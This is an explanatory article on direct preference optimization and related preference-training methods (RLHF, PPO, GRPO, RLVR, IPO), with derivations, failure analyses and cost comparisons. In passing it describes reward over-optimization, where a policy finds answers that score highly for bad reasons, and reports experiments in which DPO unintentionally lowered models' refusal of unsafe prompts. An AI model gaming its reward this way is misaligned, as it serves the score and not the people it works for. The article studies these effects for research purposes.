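# The rise and partial retreat of direct preference optimization in language model training

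## How preference training works and where direct methods entered

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has judged one better. Researchers at Stanford University published it in May 2023 as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind ChatGPT and many other assistants of the time. DPO has the same goal as RLHF but a different training procedure. It spread among openly released models within months, and Meta used it to train Llama 3 in 2024. Several developers then moved most of this training back to reinforcement learning, often using a program to check the answers, and either kept DPO as one stage among several or dropped it.

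### From a pretrained model to a reward model

A pretrained language model has been trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text, most of it from the internet. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the model into an assistant. Later work usually starts from OpenAI's version, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which turned the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps.

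The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write them, and the training set held roughly 13,000 prompts. SFT requires people who can write good answers, but people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better.

The second step collected comparisons. A preference pair is one prompt with two answers, the "chosen" one and the "rejected" one. For about 33,000 prompts, the InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers each, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. *Life after DPO* (Lambert, 2024), a lecture by a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, reports that pairs were easy to collect and worked, while training directly on a grade for each answer did not. Pairs are noisy too, as the contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

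A pair gives only an ordering, and reinforcement learning needs a number. The reward model supplies it. This is usually a copy of the SFT model whose output layer gives a single score, r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. To fit the scores to the pairs, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, an old formula for turning contests between two items into a strength for each:

$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

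Here y_c is the chosen answer, y_r the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a one-point lead gives 73 percent, and a two-point lead 88 percent. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)) over all the pairs, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, most strongly for pairs the model ranks in the wrong order.

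The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding five points to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes nothing, so the absolute level of a reward has no meaning. DPO later makes use of this. The fitted scores are also imperfect. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on the choices of contractors whose labels they had left out of training, the models predicted the preferred answer about 70 percent of the time.

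### The RLHF objective and the PPO loop

The third step trains the language model to write answers that score well. In this setting the model goes by the name of policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers. The objective, which RLHF and DPO share, is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

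Here, x is a prompt from the collection D, and y is an answer generated by the policy π_θ, whose adjustable weights are θ. E means an average over those prompts and answers, so the first term is the average reward. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the starting point (normally the SFT model). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D_KL, measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

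The KL penalty is needed because the reward model is only reliable on text similar to what it saw in training. Without the penalty, the policy will find odd answers that score highly for bad reasons, or settle on one high-scoring answer and lose its variety, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model but limits how much it can improve, while a small β makes over-optimization more likely.

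Text consists of discrete tokens, so gradients cannot flow from the score back through the sampled words to the weights. The standard recipe therefore uses reinforcement learning, and most early RLHF used proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each iteration, the policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch. The reward model scores the finished answers, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty token by token. Another network, the value model, estimates from each unfinished answer how much reward to expect. A token's advantage is roughly how much better the result was than that estimate. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and the next iteration starts with the updated policy.

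"Proximal" refers to a limit on each update. The algorithm multiplies the advantage by the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) clips that ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, the objective stops increasing once a good token is 1.2 times as likely as before. Without the clip, a single batch with unusually high rewards could change the policy too much.

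Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model trained with SFT alone in about 73 percent of comparisons. But the procedure required running the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model together, which was a burden for smaller teams.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO by showing that the objective above has an exact solution, and that one can derive from a policy and its reference model the reward for which that policy would be optimal. Using this implied reward in the Bradley–Terry loss makes it possible to fit the policy to preference pairs in the same way as a reward model. This combines steps two and three into one, without sampling answers during training. DPO and its many relatives are direct preference methods; Lambert calls them "direct alignment algorithms" in a textbook chapter of that name.

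### One prompt, three ways of supplying answers

DPO in its original form also changed where the answers come from, which has little to do with its loss function. Suppose the prompt is "Pencils cost 40 cents for three. What do twelve cost?" The right answer is $1.60.

In offline training, a developer collects the answers before training begins. Suppose a problem asks for the price of 12 items sold at three for 40 cents. The chosen answer reaches $1.60, and the rejected one multiplies 12 by 40 cents and reaches $4.80. That pair goes into a file that stays the same throughout training. After a few hundred updates, the model has stopped multiplying 12 by 40 cents, but it now divides 40 by three, rounds to 13 cents and answers $1.56. No pair in the file corrects this new mistake, and training continues to correct the old one.

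Semi-online training refreshes the answers at intervals. A copy of the model generates them, and the training code replaces the copy's weights with the current ones after every s updates. If s is 100, the $1.56 answer appears after the next refresh, at most 100 updates late, and can become the rejected answer in a new pair. Online training sets s to 1, so the current model generates the answers at every step and the rounding error can enter the data as soon as the model makes it.

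The idea of placing the three on one scale comes from *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which treats offline training as the case where s is infinite. For mathematics problems, a program sorts the sampled answers into right and wrong and draws one of each at random to make a pair. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the code skips the prompt. For open-ended requests, where no program can check the answers, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst form the pair. Larger values of s have a practical advantage because many machines can write the answers for a whole interval in parallel.

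The argument for fresh answers, according to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), is that training on a model's own output corrects failures in the situations the model actually gets into, which outside data may never expose. The size of this benefit depends on how much the model changes during training, and only experiments can measure it.

DPO is a loss function, and "offline" describes how training data is supplied, so DPO can also be run online. The Lanchantin experiments do this, as does *Ministral 3* (2026), in which the policy writes two answers per prompt and a reward model ranks them. PPO is harder to run offline, because its probability ratio lets it use slightly stale answers, but in practice only for a few updates. Whether data is offline is also separate from whether it is on-policy, meaning sampled from the model in training. If a fixed file holds answers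 from the model that training starts from, as in the original DPO procedure, the data is on-policy at the first update and becomes less so as the model changes. Answers from entirely different models are off-policy from the start. A comparison of DPO with PPO that also varies the data source therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

### GRPO and verifiable rewards

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm most associated with the later return to reinforcement learning, is PPO without the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it in February 2024 for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train well, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token while the estimate has to be right at every token. GRPO samples a group of G answers to the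 same prompt instead, scores them as r_1 to r_G, and gives answer i the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Every token in the answer receives the same A_i. If two of eight answers to the pencil question are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, every difference from the mean is zero and the prompt teaches nothing. The clipped ratio stays, and the KL penalty moves from the reward into the loss. The saving, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts it, is one of three sets of model weights: the policy and the reference model remain, and the value function goes. The price is more sampling. DeepSeekMath drew 64 answers for each question. Later users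 alter details, and Lanchantin and colleagues, for one, leave out the division by the standard deviation.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes only the source of the reward in the training objective. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Tülu 3*. They replaced the learned score with a function v(x, y) that equals a constant α if a program finds the answer correct and 0 otherwise, and kept the same KL penalty. They set α to 10. Their training set had 29,946 prompts: 7,473 grade-school word problems and 7,500 competition problems, for which the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one, and 14,973 instructions with checkable constraints on the form of the answer, each with its own test. Adding a reward model's scores to the checked reward made the results noisier. Over-optimization can still occur with a checker. As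 they lowered β and the policy moved further from its starting point, its average score across all their benchmarks tended to fall. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge precursors to the idea, including training on the results of running code.

GRPO and RLVR can be used separately, though they often appear together and people sometimes use the terms interchangeably. Tülu 3 ran RLVR with PPO, and DeepSeekMath ran GRPO with a learned reward model. The pairing became famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, which DeepSeek trained using GRPO at scale on problems with checkable answers. DPO can also learn from checked answers, as the pencil pairs show.

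### The sequence of events, and what could explain it

Rafailov and colleagues released the DPO paper on 29 May 2023, but the first strong models trained with the method took some months to appear. Hugging Face released Zephyr-β in October 2023, and the Allen Institute followed in November with Tülu 2, which applied DPO to a model with 70 billion parameters. Mistral AI used DPO for the instruction-following version of Mixtral that December. Meta's July 2024 report on Llama 3 described six rounds of post-training with DPO and no online reinforcement learning. In November 2024, Tülu 3 placed RLVR after DPO. DeepSeek-R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the centre of its recipe in January 2025, and other reasoning models did the same. Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, kept DPO as a light stage after online reinforcement learning. In June 2026, *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*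 (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) outlined half a dozen of that year's frontier recipes and named no DPO stage in any of them. Other 2026 models still used DPO. In January, Ministral 3 used it online. In August, *Thomson* (2026) described two DPO stages that replace a separate SFT stage, and in November, *Limite 1B* (2026) described a single offline pass between distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) and reinforcement learning.

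That order of events is compatible with several explanations. DPO may have produced worse models, reasoning tasks may have suited other methods, or large companies may have acquired the engineers to run something harder. Some kinds of evidence help more than others in choosing between these explanations. Mathematical analysis can show what objective the DPO loss optimizes under stated assumptions, but not whether real preference data satisfy them. Accounts of cost explain why a small team would pick DPO, but not how good the resulting model is. A published recipe can prove that training with DPO can produce a good model, but if the base model and the data changed too, it can't show how much the loss contributed. Leaderboards record which answers the judges preferred for any reason, including length. Developers' reports are the best source for what a company did and the reason it gave, but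 a poor source for what it tried and left out. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that none of the top 50 models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard had released its post-training data. Controlled comparisons, which change one factor and hold the rest fixed, can attribute a difference to the algorithm or to the freshness of the answers, but only at the scale and with the tuning the experimenters had the resources for. Lanchantin and colleagues, for example, used a single 8-billion-parameter starting model. An ablation, in which a developer removes or replaces one stage of a pipeline, measures what DPO adds to that pipeline, but the result may not carry over to one with a different SFT stage before DPO.

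## What the mathematics of DPO guarantees and where it fails

The claim that DPO has the same goal as RLHF rests on a short, correct derivation. But the derivation describes the policy a developer would reach with enough preference data about every possible answer, and no real dataset comes close. From October 2023, several groups worked out what the DPO loss permits when the data fall short, and others proposed fixes.

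### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

The derivation has four steps, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, a set of course slides, works through line by line. The first step solves the RLHF objective for its best policy. Both terms of that objective are averages over the policy's own answers, so they combine into one average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimizing

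$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is the reference model's probability for an answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. If these products summed to 1 over all answers, the expression would be a KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. They don't sum to 1, so the derivation divides them by their total, the partition function Z(x). This leaves behind a term, log Z(x), that is the same for every policy and so has no influence on which one is best. The optimum is therefore

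$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives only two answers to the pencil question, $1.60 and $4.80, each half the time. The right answer, $1.60, has a reward of 1, and the wrong one has a reward of 0. The best policy answers $1.60 about 73 percent of the time when β is 1, and more than 99.99 percent of the time when β is 0.1.

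Earlier work had derived this formula, as Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge, but it was of little practical use because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token answers.

The second step turns the formula around. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its own optimal policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

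In the pencil example with β at 1, the log-ratio term is 0.38 for the right answer and −0.62 for the wrong one, and log Z is 0.62. Adding log Z to each term gives back the rewards of 1 and 0.

The third step puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x) term, which cancels. The resulting preference probability depends only on the policy and the reference model.

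The fourth step replaces the unknown optimal policy with the one in training, π_θ, and fits it to the recorded preferences in the same way as a reward model. The result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

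Computing it takes four numbers per pair: the log-probability of each answer under the policy and under the reference model. All of them concern answers already in the dataset, so ordinary gradient descent can minimize the loss without sampling anything. If r̂(x, y) stands for the implied reward β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w\,(g_c-g_r)\big],\qquad w=\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r)-\hat r(x,y_c)\big)$$

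Here g_c and g_r are the gradients of the policy's log-probability for the chosen and the rejected answer. Each update moves the model along g_c − g_r, which pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much each pair counts. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both implied rewards are zero and the weight is 0.5. It falls to 0.12 when the chosen answer's implied reward is two points ahead and rises to 0.88 when it is two points behind, so pairs in the wrong order have the most influence. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model could degenerate.

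### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, writing the reward as a log-ratio doesn't restrict which rewards DPO can learn, up to a shift that has no effect on the result. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy, and any reward function can be put into DPO's form by such a shift. In the pencil example, subtracting 0.62 turns the rewards of 1 and 0 into 0.38 and −0.62.

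The original argument that RLHF and DPO are equivalent assumed that the Bradley–Terry formula fits people's preferences perfectly. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the two methods have the same optimal policy whenever some set of finite scores minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, even if the formula is wrong about people.

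That leaves two conditions that real data tend to violate. The first is that finite scores can reproduce the recorded preferences. If annotators compared two answers only once, the recorded preference is 100 percent for one of them, and no finite difference in scores reproduces 100 percent. The second is that the implied reward matches the true one for every prompt and every answer, which the usual claim of equivalence requires, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data*. Training on a sample can at best make the implied reward accurate on average over the kind of answers the sample contains. A typical prompt comes with only two of an astronomical number of possible answers, so what the policy does with the rest depends on how the network generalizes.

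Rafailov and colleagues asked, but did not answer, what over-optimization would look like without a separate reward model and whether a slight fall in quality late in one of their own training runs was an example of it.

### How the chosen answer can become less likely

The loss depends on the policy only through the margin, which is the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives both answers a log-probability of −50. Two quite different policies then have the same loss:

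| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | DPO loss | Chosen answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −50 | −50 | 0 | 0.693 | unchanged |
| Policy A | −48 | −52 | 4 | 0.513 | 7.4 times higher |
| Policy B | −55 | −59 | 4 | 0.513 | 148 times lower |

Both policies have a margin of 4, which becomes 0.4 when multiplied by β, so both have a loss of −log σ(0.4), or about 0.513. Their gradient weights are also equal, at about 0.40. A developer watching the loss would see equal progress, though policy B has become much less likely to write the answer that people preferred.

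Probabilities sum to 1, so other answers must have gained probability under policy B. The direct effect is tiny, since an answer with a log-probability of −50 starts with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²². But each update changes weights that all answers share, so an update that makes one refusal less likely, for example, may make refusals in general less likely. Lambert's slides show a real run with a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widened while the chosen answers' log-probability drifted down.

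In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect likelihood displacement, which they define as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers even as training lowers the loss. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

One experiment tested whether DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer even without long answers or large datasets. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree in a single one-token word. Models of 1 to 8 billion parameters went through a round of SFT on the preferred words, then DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The preferred word's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words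 that gained were harmless variants such as "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the words that gained most included "Yes", the opposite of the preferred answer.

This happens because of how a language model picks its next token. The network computes a hidden vector from the text so far, and each token in the vocabulary has an output vector. The better a token's output vector lines up with the hidden vector, the more likely the token is. A DPO update for "No" over "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. These two words have similar meanings, so the subtraction removes much of what they share. The remainder may have little to do with "No" and may line up with "Yes". Razin and colleagues proved a version of this under the simplifying assumption that training can adjust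 the hidden vectors freely.

For longer answers, the same analysis gives a measure of how similar a pair looks to the model, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_c,H_r\rangle-\lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

H_c is the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the chosen answer, and H_r is the same sum for the rejected answer. Razin and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by this score and ran DPO on subsets of 512 pairs. The chosen answers' log-probability fell more on subsets with higher scores and rose on those with low scores. The number of edits separating the two answers, a measure suggested earlier, did not predict these changes.

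They then used DPO to try to make models refuse unsafe prompts more often. For each prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers, and a judge model marked each as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. Since Llama already refused most of these prompts, more than 70 percent of the pairs contained two refusals. Training on these pairs instead cut its refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. For Gemma-2B-IT, the rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. The declines were similar on prompts outside the training set.

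This dataset was unusually narrow, with only one kind of request and mostly near-identical pairs, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary chat training. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's record in general instruction following that displacement is probably benign there in many cases. But a developer who uses DPO to improve the safety of a model that is already fairly safe will get many pairs like these.

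The most common repair adds a likelihood term to the loss, so that training also rewards the chosen answer's own log-probability:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\big]$$

This breaks the tie between policies A and B. With α at 0.01, policy B's loss is 0.07 higher because it gives the chosen answer a log-probability seven points lower. Meta included a likelihood term in the loss for Llama 3. ORPO, a variant that merges SFT and preference training into one stage, also has a likelihood term and drops the reference model (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024, *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*).

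In the refusal experiment, adding a likelihood term prevented the drop, but removing the similar pairs worked better. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rate more than it did with the likelihood term. Keeping up to 15 percent gave much the same result, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Drawing the pairs from the model itself is often good advice, but here it did not prevent the drop and was the reason so many pairs contained two refusals.

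### Answers missing from the data

If both answers in a pair lose probability, the loss doesn't determine which other answers gain it. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can go wrong in a minimal example with one prompt, three possible answers, and a dataset containing a single pair, in which y₁ beats y₂.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
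| A policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The policy PPO finds | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Let a and b be the policy's probabilities for y₁ and y₂. The reference probabilities are equal and cancel, so the loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which reaches its minimum of zero when b is zero, for any positive a. A policy that answers y₃ nine times out of ten and never answers y₂ therefore has the same loss as one that always answers y₁. PPO can't arrive at that policy, because its closed-form optimum has the reference probability as a factor, and that probability is zero for y₃.

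Xu and colleagues proved more generally that any policy PPO can reach with a reward model fitted to the dataset also minimizes the DPO loss, and that DPO has further minimizers PPO can't reach. So DPO can also arrive at any policy that PPO reaches by exploiting a flaw in the reward model. In a test with small neural networks, eight prompts and eight possible answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that answer was absent from the data. The reward model also overrated such answers, but PPO's KL penalty, which applies to whatever the policy generates, kept their probabilities low.

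The example proves that the DPO loss allows a bad policy, but not that training will find it, since gradient descent starts from the reference model and may stop at a better minimum. Song and colleagues also object that the example is extreme, because it lets the implied reward be wrong by any amount and assumes that y₁ always beats y₂, which under Bradley–Terry requires an infinite reward. Moreover, language models give every answer some probability, so an exact zero in the reference model doesn't occur. If y₃ started at 2 percent, PPO could raise it too, and would if the reward model scored it highly.

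Moving probability to answers outside the data can even be the right thing to do. If both answers in every pair are mediocre, a model that learns what makes one better than the other should make both less likely and write something better. Song and colleagues showed this in a simulation with 100 answers, each described by 16 numbers, and a reward that was a weighted sum of those numbers. The preference pairs covered only 50 of the answers and left out the best one. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the preferred answers in the data less likely and the best answer more likely.

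The result depended on the answers sharing features. In a second simulation, with 500 unrelated answers and data on half of them, nothing learned about one answer applied to another. DPO still raised the average probability of the unseen answers, with no information about which were good. Language models are somewhere between these two cases. Their answers share many features, but the example of "No" and "Never" shows that shared features can be misleading.

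### One-sided preferences and the IPO loss

The critique by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues applies even to answers that are in the data. Suppose people always prefer y to y′. Bradley–Terry can represent this only with an infinite difference in reward, which no finite KL penalty can outweigh. The optimal policy therefore never answers y′, however large β is.

Small samples can make preferences look unanimous when they aren't. If 80 percent of people prefer y and three of them label the pair, all three will choose y about half the time. With one label per pair, the data always look unanimous. In the worked example, the loss falls from 0.513 at a margin of 4 to 0.018 at 40 and about 0.00005 at 100, and it keeps falling as the margin grows. β affects how fast the loss flattens out but doesn't limit how far the policy can move.

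RLHF fits its reward model to the same unanimous labels, so in theory it has the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids it in practice because developers regularize the reward model and never fit it perfectly, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty can balance them. On this account, fitting a separate reward model provided some unintended protection, which DPO removes.

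Their alternative comes from a more general objective. It maximizes the average of Ψ(p), minus the usual KL penalty, where p is the probability that a person prefers the policy's answer to one from the distribution that produced the data. If Bradley–Terry holds, RLHF and DPO correspond to Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), a function that grows without limit as p approaches 1. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.4 to it. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3, although almost everyone preferred the answer already. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses Ψ(p) = p instead, which can't exceed 1. The resulting loss can also train directly on preference pairs:

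$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

IPO's loss sets a target of 1/(2β) for the margin, which is 5 when β is 0.1, and penalizes overshooting it as much as falling short. If there are two answers, the reference model gives them equally often and one is always preferred, DPO's optimum is to give the preferred answer every time. IPO's optimum gives it 99 percent of the time when β is 0.1, 62 percent when β is 1 and 51 percent when β is 10, so β again controls the distance from the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference by training small policies for 18,000 steps on problems with three possible answers. When one answer had won all its comparisons, DPO converged on giving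 that answer alone at every β they tried, and IPO did not. The researchers used toy problems and left tests on language models to later work.

IPO doesn't prevent likelihood displacement. Policies A and B both have a margin of 4, so their IPO losses are equal too. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the general point that IPO keeps the ratio of two answers' probabilities close to its reference value, but not the individual probabilities. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with both IPO and DPO. IPO also doesn't help with answers missing from the data. In an appendix, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe a case with three answers and data on only two, in which infinitely many policies minimize the loss.

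DPO's defenders usually answer this critique by saying that nobody trains it to convergence. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a standard remedy, and Alfano and colleagues write that people usually run DPO for only a few epochs (passes over the data) to keep the policy from drifting. Stopping early works, but it gives up part of the theory, because the policy's distance from the reference model then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β. Lambert describes DPO as stepping towards an exact solution determined by the data and β, but when the labels are unanimous, that solution is infinitely far away.

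### Coverage and the case for fresh samples

Song and colleagues asked how much of the space of answers the data must cover for DPO to have any guarantee. They made three assumptions that favour DPO: the pairs come from the reference model, true rewards are bounded, and DPO's implied reward is accurate to within a small average error ε on the reference model's answers.

Their condition of global coverage requires a constant C such that no policy, however strange, makes any answer more than C times as likely as the reference model does:

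$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C\qquad\text{for every policy }\pi\text{ and every }x, y$$

In effect, the reference model must give every answer a probability of at least 1/C. If it does, DPO falls short of the best achievable value of the RLHF objective by at most an amount proportional to C√ε. Without this minimum, a policy can meet all the assumptions and still have a value of minus infinity.

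The proof again uses three answers, of which the reference model produces only y₁ and y₂. Suppose β is 0.1 and the implied reward is 0.01 too low for both. The policy's probabilities for y₁ and y₂ are then e^(−0.1) times their optimal values and sum to 0.905. The remaining 9.5 percent has to go to y₃, which the reference model never produces, so the KL divergence is infinite. A small reward error on y₁ and y₂ has given y₃ a large probability, and the DPO loss doesn't reflect this because it is computed only on answers in the dataset. Song and colleagues proved that IPO fails in the same way.

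For online RLHF, a weaker condition is enough. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed 2R/β. The ratio above then needs to be bounded only for policies within that distance, a condition Song and colleagues call local coverage. The scores must be bounded, because PPO would also fail if the reward model gave y₃ an infinite score. Song and colleagues argue that assuming bounded scores is reasonable because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards. DPO's implied reward is a logarithm of a probability ratio and has no such natural limit.

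This theorem explains why sampling during training could matter even when both methods start from the same pairs. RLHF measures the KL divergence on answers sampled from the current policy, so a drift towards y₃ shows up as soon as y₃ is sampled. But the theorem gives little indication of how large the advantage is. An answer with a log-probability of −50 makes C at least e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, which makes the bound useless. The local constant can be nearly as large, because a policy that mostly copies the reference model but gives this one answer 10 percent of the time has a KL divergence of only about 5. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local constant can be exponentially large, but they assume that it isn't.

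Song and colleagues also tested the effect of the KL penalty separately. Their hybrid method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on answers sampled from the current policy. It needs no labels for these answers and no reward model. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 was 50.5 percent with HyPO and 44.4 percent with DPO, and the KL divergence was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rates were 46.4 percent and 42.2 percent. So part of what DPO lacks is a penalty on its own current output. HyPO still did worse than published PPO results on the task, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better than an implied one.

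DPO's defenders can answer that the original procedure was never meant for arbitrary data. Rafailov and colleagues sampled both answers from the SFT model that also served as the reference. For datasets from other sources, they first ran SFT on the chosen answers to bring the reference model closer to the data. Sampling pairs from the model makes training more likely to cover the answers it tends to give, but doesn't guarantee global coverage, since the counterexample above already assumes such pairs. Lambert writes that the main reason people give for thinking DPO has a lower ceiling is its use of old completions or completions from other models, and that online versions alleviate this problem. He considers the practical effect of displacement poorly understood.

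Theorists have since found offline losses with better guarantees. According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), two variants need the data to cover only one good policy, instead of every conceivable one. One is DPO with an added SFT term, which developers also use against displacement. The other, χ²PO, changes the regularization to penalize large departures from the reference model more heavily. The paper proposes a third method, PEPO, which aims to provide such protection without learning an explicit reward, even when the developer doesn't know which distribution the answers came from, as with many public datasets. PEPO splits the preference data into separate parts and trains a small DPO-style policy on each.

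## The engineering case against PPO in 2023

Developers who took up DPO in 2023 did so mostly for practical reasons. PPO needed more memory, generated answers during training, and had many settings and few working open implementations. Several groups measured how much memory and time it took, but the claim that it was unstable and hard to tune rested mainly on testimony from people who had tried it, some of whom were presenting an alternative. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues provided better evidence the following spring in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), publishing a working pipeline along with its code, settings and failed runs.

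### Memory

DPO needs only two of PPO's four models, the policy and the reference model. How much memory this saves depends on how many of the models are being trained, because training a model takes far more memory than keeping it frozen.

Suppose, for illustration, that all the models have 7 billion parameters. In a common setup, each parameter of a model in training takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimizer, which stores a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past gradients. A frozen model needs only the 2 bytes for the weight. A model in training therefore takes 112 GB and a frozen one 14 GB.

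| | In training | Frozen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with separate value and reward models | policy 112, value 112 | reference 14, reward 14 | 252 GB |
| PPO with a value head on the policy | policy 112 | reference 14, reward 14 | 140 GB |
| DPO | policy 112 | reference 14 | 126 GB |
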